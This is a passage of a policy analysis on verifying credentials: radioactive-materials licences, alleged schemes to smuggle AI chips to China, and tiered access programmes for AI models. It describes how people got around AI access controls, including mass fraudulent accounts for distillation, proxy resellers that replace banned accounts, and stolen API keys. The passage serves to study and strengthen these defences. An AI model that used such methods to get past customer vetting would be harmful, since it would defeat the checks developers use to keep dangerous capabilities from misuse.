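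The proposal failed in March 2024 when the four commissioners split two to two. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) lists Chair Hanson and Commissioner Crowell in favour. Commissioners Caputo and Wright approved only minor changes. Caputo (2024), in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*, objected that the rule would affect more than 4,000 licensees without any quantified benefit. She had found only one reported event involving a category 3 source between January 2017 and February 2024. Wright (2024), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, saw no evidence of a threat that would justify the burden. The Commission had split the same way in 2009 over tracking category 3 sources.

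The cost is less than $5,800 per licensee, even if licensees paid all of it. The University of Washington accident cost nearly seven times as much as the whole rule. If economic damage counts, a 15% chance of preventing one loss of that size would justify the rule's cost, as would a 2.3% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss.

But the NRC does not count economic damage. It told The Washington Times (2024) that it still assesses dirty bombs mainly by prompt deaths and the direct health effects of radiation. GAO acknowledges that these would be unlikely even with quantities much larger than category 3, so the rule has almost no benefit by the NRC's measure. Caputo wrote that security measures "should be proportionate to the risk". Both sides accept proportional checks, and much of their disagreement is about which harms to count.

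The NRC formally abandoned the rule on 2 April 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024). Later that year, GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) found that the NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring central tracking and stronger verification for category 3. GAO's latest update, from March 2026, records no further action on confirmation. The NRC has also postponed its work on security features for licences, such as QR codes, and expects to finish in early 2027.

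The NRC has proposed relaxing the security rules for the more dangerous categories. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to the Physical Protection* (2026) would end the ten-yearly reinvestigation of people with unescorted access and the weekly checks that category 2 material is still in place. None of the changes it lists would remove the duty to confirm category 1 and 2 licences or extend it to category 3. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timetable (2026) lists the final rule for 31 March 2027.

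### Orders that add up

Sellers check licences according to the size of each order, but the danger depends on how much the buyer collects in total. A buyer can get a category 2 quantity by placing two large category 3 orders with different sellers. Neither seller has to contact the regulator, although a single category 2 order would require it.

Honest licensees also have a reason to stay below a threshold, since meeting the requirements above it costs more. HSToday reports GAO's concern that licensees can store several category 3 quantities at one site, each just under the category 2 threshold. The NRC replied that it was clarifying its guidance on how to add quantities together, but GAO did not think this would solve the problem.

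Extending confirmation to category 3 would have lowered the threshold tenfold without removing it. Someone trying to assemble a category 2 quantity from unconfirmed purchases would have needed more than ten orders instead of two, which would have made the fraud much harder. If one seller in three confirmed licences voluntarily, two orders would both go unconfirmed 44% of the time, but eleven would all go unconfirmed only about 1% of the time.

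A more reliable solution is to keep a running total of each buyer's purchases. The License Verification System can do this for categories 1 and 2 because sellers report those sales to the national register. For category 3, a seller who phoned the regulator could confirm that a licence was valid but might not learn how much its holder had already bought elsewhere. AI regulators would need a similar total to enforce any limit on computing power, because a customer could split a training run among several cloud providers.

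### Forged licences and fraudulently obtained ones

Making a forged licence look more convincing does not add it to the issuer's records, so one enquiry by a foreign seller was enough to expose GAO's forgery. An enquiry would also expose an altered licence, because its terms would not match those on file. The NRC decided in 2008 that replacing some 20,000 paper licences would be impractical and too expensive. Confirming licences with the issuer offers much of the same protection while leaving the paper licences in use.

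Checking with the regulators would not have exposed the sham companies of 2007 and 2016, because the regulators had really licensed them. If the seller in 2016 had telephoned the regulator about the genuine licence it received, the regulator would have vouched for the buyer. Only better checks before the regulator issued the licence could have prevented this.

Site visits were the most effective of those checks. Examiners made or planned a visit for four of the five applications, and three of those applications failed. The one application with no planned visit succeeded. But the official who granted a licence in 2016 had seen the empty unit, so requiring visits is not enough if examiners accept promises about what the applicant will do later.

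GAO found the same weakness in a Defense Department programme that passes on surplus military equipment. Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017) reports that investigators applied on behalf of a fictitious agency. Officials suggested changes to the application, approved it and then approved requests for controlled items, which the investigators collected from three sites. The department was both issuer and verifier, so staff who checked its records would have found a properly approved agency. An AI developer that vets its own customers also fills both roles and has the same weakness.

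### What a handful of tests can show

One successful purchase proves that a gap exists, but estimating how often a fraud would succeed takes many more attempts. In 2022, two of GAO's three orders went through. Even if the three sellers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 9% to 99%. Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov's fraud failure and a $6 billion DIA deal* (2015) quotes GAO's caution that its undercover tests of health insurance applications did not represent applicants as a whole.

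Unlike real criminals, the investigators had legal authority for what they did, so the threat of prison could not deter them. The tests therefore show how well the checks detected fraud but not how well the law discouraged it. The investigators also deliberately left their premises empty in 2016. A well-funded fraudster would probably have equipped them, so the two unsuccessful applications may make the system look safer than it is.

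The tests also do not show how many people attempt this kind of fraud. Caputo could accept all of GAO's results and still conclude that hardly anyone was trying, but her count of reported events is weak evidence for that, because a seller who accepts a forged licence does not know there is anything to report. GAO cites 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk material since 1990. In one, in 2019, a technician stole three devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, planned to release the material at a shopping mall. Such cases are evidence that some people want the material, but a thief with access to it at work does not need a false licence.

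Regular test orders placed with randomly chosen sellers would at least give a usable estimate of how often the checks fail. If 5 of 100 orders went through, the true rate would probably lie between 2% and 11%. Regulators could repeat the tests after changing a rule to see whether the change had worked. AI companies could test their customer checks in the same way. With only a few dozen permit holders, though, regulators would have to investigate each failure individually.

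## Court cases on the diversion of export-controlled AI chips

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Department of Commerce to send the most advanced AI chips to China. People who smuggle these chips stand to gain or lose a great deal, unlike GAO's undercover investigators. US prosecutors have described in some detail what a number of them allegedly did, and these court cases are the fullest public record of attacks on a credential for AI computing power.

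Except where a defendant has pleaded guilty, everything in the table is an allegation.

| Case | Goods | False statement or document | What the checks did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers, 2024–25 | Records naming a Southeast Asian company as the end user; dummy servers | The manufacturer's audit missed the fraud | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large, one newly charged |
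| EarthMade | More than $300 million of servers, 2023–24 | Papers naming permitted end users and destinations | The servers left the United States | One man charged |
| Thai orders | One order of $170 million and a later one for 500 servers, 2023–24 | Signed certificates naming Thai companies | The chipmaker could not verify the first buyer; neither sale went through | Three people charged |
| Houston | At least $160 million of chips, 2024–25 | Certificates that the chips would stay in the United States; false shipping papers | Many chips got out; agents stopped some | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
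| Tampa | 400 chips exported, two further exports attempted, 2023–25 | A sham estate agency as the buyer; fake contracts | Two exports went through and officers stopped two | Four people charged; one guilty plea |

### False end users instead of forged licences

The smugglers in these cases allegedly made their sales look as though they did not need an export licence, and none of the cases seems to involve a forged one. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the shipments' papers gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. According to prosecutors, exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time, so the papers appeared valid when the goods left.

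The credential under attack was therefore the end-user certificate, or the record used in its place. The buyer issues it, so the seller can verify it only by investigating the buyer.

In the Houston case, false statements could make the sale look entirely domestic. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) describes certificates falsely stating that the chips would remain in the United States, and business addresses that were vacant office suites. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says that a related group allegedly relabelled Nvidia chips with the name of a fake company and described them as generic computer parts. Customs officers would then have had no obvious reason to ask about a licence.

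The Tampa group allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a front company that, despite its name, had never taken part in a property deal. GAO's investigators set up similar sham companies to obtain radioactive material, but in the Tampa case prosecutors say that chips actually reached China.

### The audit that counted dummy servers

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian server manufacturer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the March 2026 indictment, which does not name Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran the Taiwan office, told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers in that company's name. They allege that a shipping firm then repacked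 the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The only diverted sum that the department specifies is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025, although news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted.

Super Micro's compliance team, which was supposed to prevent diversion, checked the buyer's stock in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that these were replicas that did not work and that the real servers had already gone to China. Some of the replicas allegedly reappeared at a Department of Commerce inspection that December. Security cameras recorded Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", helping to prepare them. He then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as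 an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

The audit found the right number of boxes in a warehouse. But the buyer had rented the warehouse, and two Super Micro managers allegedly took part in the scheme. The Chip Security Act aims to have location checks built into the chips. These checks would not depend on what a buyer chose to display.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The counts include conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates his written plea agreement to 12 November and reports that he must testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Super Micro is not a defendant and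 says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment that prosecutors brought on 8 December. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) names the three defendants as Liaw, Chang and Shuwei Shao. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) identifies Shao as the head of a Chinese electronics company who works with Singapore-based Megaspeed.

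Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme happened roughly as prosecutors describe, but it does not establish what Liaw, Chang or Shao knew or did.

### The order that a chipmaker stopped

A much simpler check stopped a $170 million order, according to the prosecutors' account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. In October 2023, a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware firm, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers would not go to China or any other country with heightened export requirements.

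The buyer paid more than $20 million in advance in January 2024. In emails about the compliance review, he asked the seller to copy in two associates. The seller noticed that one of them had a company based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In February, the chipmaker tried but failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale did not go through.

This outcome is better than the incentives would suggest, since the seller already held $20 million of the customer's money. But the seller also had a reputation and an export business to protect, and the chipmaker, which could hold up the order, had not negotiated it. In the Super Micro case, people at the seller allegedly helped the buyer pass the seller's own checks.

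The chipmaker also treated being unable to verify the certificate as a reason to stop, and did not have to prove that it was false. A regulator could adopt the same rule for licence applications. Some honest buyers would lose their orders as a result, especially small companies with little public record.

The same man allegedly tried again in April 2024, when he sought to buy another 500 servers from the same seller in the name of a second Thai company. That deal also failed. Prosecutors did not charge the three defendants until March 2026, more than two years after the first order collapsed. If smugglers lose only time when an attempt fails, they can keep trying.

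### Shipments stopped on the way out

In the other cases, investigators intercepted some of the goods after the sale. The Houston network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities in October 2025. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Commerce agents stopped 32 of the chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider operation. Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, one of whom headed the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company.

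The Tampa case is far smaller. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Officers stopped two later exports, of ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips. The group allegedly received $3.89 million from China. One Tampa man pleaded guilty in December 2026, according to Axelbank's *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (2026).

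The alleged fraud at EarthMade, a Californian computer dealer, came to light too late to stop the shipments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of the owner, Greg Lui, whom prosecutors accuse of using false paperwork and shipping through third countries. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) describes one order from the indictment, in which Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. An associate later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. EarthMade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving servers rather than paying for them, so a bank might have noticed something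 wrong before an export official did.

Few details are available about two further cases. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports a guilty plea in Los Angeles over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. They allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips, a much newer Nvidia model, entered China, according to EconoTimes.

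### Whether effort rises with the sums involved

The smallest and largest cases fit the claim that more valuable credentials attract more effort. In the smallest, in Tampa, a sham estate agency and fake contracts were apparently enough. The largest, the Super Micro scheme, allegedly needed thousands of replica servers, rented warehouses, staged inspections and the help of a co-founder.

In the cases in between, the care taken did not rise steadily with the value of the orders. The Thai orders were worth about as much as the whole Houston scheme but seem to have been carelessly prepared. In June 2023, when one of the group asked for details such as customers and revenue to satisfy a seller, another allegedly replied "I'm not breaking my back" and said he had already faked them. Later he asked the seller to copy in a man whose company was in China. The Houston group allegedly used shell companies,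 false certificates and vacant offices, and moved money through several countries.

Effort also seems to rise much more slowly than value. The goods in the Super Micro case were worth $2.5 billion, about 640 times what the Tampa group received. If each replica server cost $2,000 (an invented figure), the 2,107 in the audit would have cost $4.2 million, slightly more than the Tampa group received in total but less than 0.2% of the value of the Super Micro goods. The pattern is milder for banknotes, where the cost of a fake rises with its face value but less than proportionally.

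Much of the extra effort was a response to checking. Smugglers have a reason to build replica servers only if they expect someone to count the servers. Super Micro audited a customer that had bought billions of dollars' worth of equipment, while the summaries of the Tampa case mention no inspection. Smugglers may put more effort into a large order because they have more to gain or because it attracts inspectors, and court cases are not enough to tell these causes apart. This matters to regulators because, if effort responds mainly to checks, each new check will stop careless smugglers, but the best-funded ones will learn from it what they have to imitate.

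### Why the court record may mislead

Because only detected schemes reach court, effort could seem to rise steeply with value in these cases even if it does not rise at all. In a hypothetical set of 100 small smuggling schemes and 100 large ones, half of each group is elaborate and half is crude. Customs officers find 10 of the 50 crude small schemes but only 1 of the 50 elaborate ones. Large schemes involve so many people and bank transfers that investigators find a fifth of both kinds, or 10 crude and 10 elaborate. In court, 1 in 11 of the small schemes would then be elaborate, compared with half of the large ones.

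Large schemes may also be easier to find and more attractive to prosecute. A customer that spends $2.5 billion leaves records with manufacturers, banks and freight companies, and any of its employees can become a witness. Prosecutors with limited time will prefer such a case to one about a few dozen chips. The value of the typical court case is therefore weak evidence of the value of the typical scheme.

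Chips and rules were changing at the same time. The Tampa group exported A100s, the Houston group H100s and H200s, and the Super Micro indictment also covers the newer B200. Newer chips are more powerful and more expensive, and demand for all of them was growing quickly. Two schemes with the same number of chips and equally good forgeries could therefore involve very different sums. The delay before charges also makes it harder to compare cases over time. EarthMade's alleged shipments were in 2023 and 2024, but the indictment came in September 2026. Smugglers who began in 2026 may not appear in court until 2028.

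The descriptions of these schemes depend on different kinds of evidence. Prosecutors have security footage from the Super Micro warehouse, which makes that scheme look elaborate, and text messages from the Thai orders, which make that one look careless. The impressions might be reversed if the evidence were swapped. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants across five American prosecutions, with guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, so these accounts may still change in court.

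These cases are still good evidence that people will go to great lengths for access to AI chips. They show which kinds of lies work and which checks have failed. They cannot be used to estimate what share of end-user certificates are false, because courts do not record how many are true.

### How many chips got through, and at what premium

Estimates of the whole trade vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

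EarthMade's order of 27 servers came to about $281,000 per server. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers, or 71,000 chips if each server held the usual eight. The number would be lower if many of the servers had newer, more expensive chips, and some may not have reached China. Even so, a single buyer may have obtained a large fraction of the think tank's middle estimate for the whole country in a year. Either investigators found one of the largest schemes, or the upper part of the range is more realistic.

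A smuggler still has to pay for the chips, so a false certificate is worth only the difference between their American and Chinese prices, less his expenses. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with B200 chips were selling in China at a premium of about 50%, and that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had arrived there in three months. At that premium, a $170 million order would bring in at most $85 million before freight, bribes and middlemen. One of the men behind the Thai orders allegedly wrote of "millions of dollars in profits per order", which may mean much less.

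An official who decided how strictly to check a sale from its invoice price would therefore be using the wrong figure. The right figure is the premium, which falls when the US government licenses more chips for China and rises when it tightens the rules.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for catching chip diversion, is small. Its 2025 fiscal year budget for export controls on all kinds of goods was about $191 million, less than 8% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. At the time, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, the region through which most of the alleged shipments passed. Prison terms do not compensate for this limited enforcement capacity. The maximum for conspiring to violate the export control law is 20 years whether the chips are worth $4 million or $2.5 billion, so it deters less as the potential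 gain grows.

### The licence rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department responded by requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to countries that smugglers had been using as stopovers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. (The official text calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November. The bureau is still accepting comments on the interim rule and may revise it.

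Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need a licence for the five countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

The rule also covers remote access to computing power. A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent time on chips in a foreign data centre. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

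The main change for the five countries is that exporters now have to apply for a licence, so an official can examine the buyer before anything ships. Before November, a buyer could remove the need for a licence by falsely stating that servers were staying in Malaysia. EarthMade's alleged shipments to Malaysia and Singapore and both of the Thai orders would apparently need a licence now. The servers in the Super Micro case very probably would too, although prosecutors have not said which Southeast Asian country the buyer was in.

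The rule would have made less difference in the Houston case, where the chips were falsely certified as staying in the United States. A smuggler who describes AI chips as computer parts will not apply for a licence, and only an inspection of the goods will reveal that he needed one.

When exporters do apply for a licence, fraud is likely to move to the application, and officials could license a sham company, as they did in GAO's tests. The Commerce Department will often have to judge a foreign company from documents the company supplied, and the Houston network allegedly used vacant offices as its business addresses. The exemption also makes an American headquarters more valuable. Three of the five cases in the table involve companies in the United States that allegedly bought chips for China, so the exemption's reporting requirements will have to provide much of the scrutiny that licensing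 provides elsewhere.

The bureau bases its checks on the chips' destination and the buyer's ownership. Value matters mainly in the rule for data centres, which applies only above a significant volume. This approach is sensible if destination predicts diversion better than price does, as the routes in these cases suggest. It also gives smugglers a reason to route chips through another country. The rule addresses this with the threat of import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

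### Nvidia's position

Nvidia, whose chips feature in nearly all of these cases, long played down the problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. According to the later indictment, at least $510 million worth of Super Micro's servers went to China between late April and mid-May of that year. The replica servers were meant to hide evidence of such diversion. The charges do not suggest that Huang knew, and Nvidia is not a defendant.

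That July, the company argued that building data centres from smuggled chips was a "losing proposition", since it provides service and support only for authorised products. Lack of support must make smuggled chips less useful, which should lower what buyers will pay for them. The reported 50% premium suggests that this has not lowered the price enough to remove the incentive to smuggle.

EconoTimes reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a new compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board. Congress had scheduled Huang to appear at a House session on 1 December and a Senate hearing on export controls on 3 December.

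A chipmaker is in a good position to detect false end users. It can compare orders from many server manufacturers, so it may notice when the same buyer or unfamiliar address appears in several. It also controls the supply of chips, and the $170 million order collapsed after a chipmaker tried and failed to verify the end user. The effect of Nvidia's new officer will depend largely on whether that person can delay a sale of that size when the buyer's papers are in order but nobody can confirm that the buyer is real.

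## Reported breaches of restricted access to AI models

People can use advanced AI without smuggled chips, since an account with a company that runs a powerful model may be enough. The company decides what each account can do. Ordinary accounts are easy to get, but their models refuse many dangerous requests. Customers who prove their identity can ask for fewer refusals, and those who pass further checks can use the models with the strongest abilities in hacking or biology.

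Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, recommend limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses, since this gives attackers fewer openings. They also recommend training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people use them. Vetting matters more while those other defences are weak. In mid-2026 Anthropic widened access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, but only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, no developer the company knew of had yet built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

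### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's general models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills used to find and fix a weakness can also be used to exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access for security professionals in October. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
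|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits weaknesses | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

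For Defense Access, individuals have to show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. This should exclude anyone who has only a passport scan, which sold for about $15 in 2018. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Individuals and organisations both have to describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant does security testing. A company's own testing team needs proof of an established security programme, and someone with authority over the systems must approve each test in advance. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. Some of the companies named on fraudulent code-signing certificates in 2017 were about a month old, so they would have failed the one-year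 requirement.

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check at the source, such as a public registry or a certifier's own page, and says a screenshot usually isn't enough. A similar check, an enquiry to the issuer, exposed GAO's forged radioactive materials licence.

Organisations applying for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and must say which tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Requiring proof of need limits the number of these credentials, whether or not the applicants are honest.

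A genuine identity is not enough for any tier. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives several grounds for refusal, including the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel the customer to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An identity check cannot settle these judgements because they concern what might happen after Anthropic issues the credential.

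### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. OpenAI describes two tiers above standard access, with a separate approval for its newest hacking model.

| Access | What it adds | Who can get it | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with ordinary safeguards | Ordinary customers | No special approval |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification, then a review |
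| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on newer general models | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| GPT-6 Cyber | The newest specialised model | Approved Red organisations | Approval for this model; by default, programs can connect only from listed network addresses |

Organisations first submit an application form, and an outside verification company checks the business. OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Individuals need a paid plan and a government ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

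OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports what share of a set of advanced hacking requests the company's models completed at each access tier. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. By this rough measure, an attacker gains almost all the extra value by moving from Blue to Red, and OpenAI adds checks at that step.

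The measure covers refusals and gives little information about skill. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of writing exploits but lower on a test of finding and reporting weaknesses. So a Red credential is valuable largely because the model refuses less.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 and describes it in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as a model for finding exploitable weaknesses and developing fixes. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a few approved customers could use it at first, because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if malicious users gained access.

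OpenAI has a separate access programme for GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. In May 2026 it announced access for vetted developers and US government partners working on defences against biological threats, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In September it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

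Both companies' cybersecurity programmes require more proof from customers for capabilities that could do more harm, and how much a customer spends matters much less. OpenAI tells customers that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak. This approach is a sensible defence against hackers, but an attacker may want something from a model other than help with hacking.

### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

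On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies allegedly used these exchanges for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic says that these campaigns broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions. It does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

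| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it allegedly wanted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Data attached to requests, which it traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, image analysis | Data attached to requests, which matched senior employees' public profiles |
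| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Data attached to requests, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic or a cloud company had issued the accounts, so this was large-scale fraudulent issuance rather than forgery.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The same accounts now gave access to a better model. A credential can therefore become more valuable overnight without any change in the checks its holder passed.

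MiniMax's shift of traffic to the new model is weaker evidence that fraud follows value than it appears. Anthropic reports that the traffic moved but does not report that it grew, so the total effort may have stayed the same. Honest customers also switch to new models, and Anthropic does not say how many did so on the same day. If 40% of ordinary traffic also moved that day, MiniMax's behaviour was hardly unusual.

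The case is better evidence about which credentials attackers want. The three companies allegedly sought general abilities, such as coding and reasoning, which Anthropic sells to ordinary customers after light checks. A competitor could save a great deal of time and money by copying these abilities, so the harm someone could do by hacking with these accounts would be a poor guide to their value. Stricter vetting for hacking tools would not have hindered the copying.

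Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for the types of account that fraudsters had used most. It also built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts, and shares technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. These measures matter because checking every account closely would be difficult. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that know-your-customer checks on renting computing power for training usually concern large, identifiable customers with long-running jobs. A company that serves a finished model handles huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs.

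The number of accounts is a poor measure of how serious the fraud was. Each account made about 690 exchanges on average. If Anthropic had closed accounts twice as fast, the same 16 million exchanges would have needed about 48,000 accounts. Better enforcement would have made the fraud look worse, just as short-lived certificates made the trade in signed malware look worse. The number of exchanges that got through is more informative, though it does not show how much the rival models improved.

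Anthropic says it identified each of the three companies with high confidence, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. But it describes its evidence without publishing the underlying records, and it competes with all three. It also has a policy interest in the accusation, because it supports export controls on chips and argued in the same statement that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. None of this makes the accusation false. Anthropic could measure the volume of traffic directly, but it had to infer who was behind the traffic and what they did with the answers.

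### Resold accounts and stolen keys

The three companies allegedly got much of their access from proxy services, which resell the use of Claude and other leading models. According to Anthropic, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers and replaced the accounts that Anthropic closed with new ones.

This is a wholesale market. The network does the work of getting past the checks for all its customers, so a buyer does not have to deceive anyone in person. The sellers of vaccination certificates and signing services worked similarly. This also means a developer cannot infer the purpose of a fraudulent account from how its owner obtained it. Some of the network's customers may have bought access simply because they lived in countries where Claude was not on sale.

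Resellers can get accounts by creating them fraudulently or by stealing them. Anthropic's figures cover only the fraudulently created accounts. The rules of the restricted programmes show that both companies take theft seriously, but these precautions are only indirect evidence of how often thieves succeed.

OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key, a small device that is much harder to copy than a password. The original deadline was 1 September 2026, but OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October. Biometric Update explains that the identity check connects a real person to the account, and the key then protects the account. The check defends against fraudulent issuance and the key against theft, so neither can replace the other.

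Programs usually identify themselves with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the account until the key expires or the owner cancels it. Anthropic's Defense Access has allowed only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it allows no API keys. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average, and a one-year key for another six months, unless someone noticed the theft and cancelled it. A shorter life makes a stolen key less valuable, which reduces the incentive to steal it.

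Both companies also try to prevent customers from passing on their access. Under OpenAI's published application terms, customers may not share or sell their Daybreak credentials without written consent and must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. False statements in the application are a material breach of contract. If misuse of the credentials leads to third-party claims, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

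That last term makes the customer pay for misuse, which gives it more reason to watch its own staff. This addresses a weakness in the banknote model, where checking depends on who bears the loss. But the threat of having to pay works only on customers with something to lose, and the front companies used in chip smuggling had little. OpenAI does not expect its application checks to prevent all misuse.

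Anthropic uses a practical restriction as well as a contractual one. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access on behalf of clients. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's own staff operate the model and the client sees only a finished report, so the client never holds a credential that it could lose or sell.

### Claude Mythos Preview

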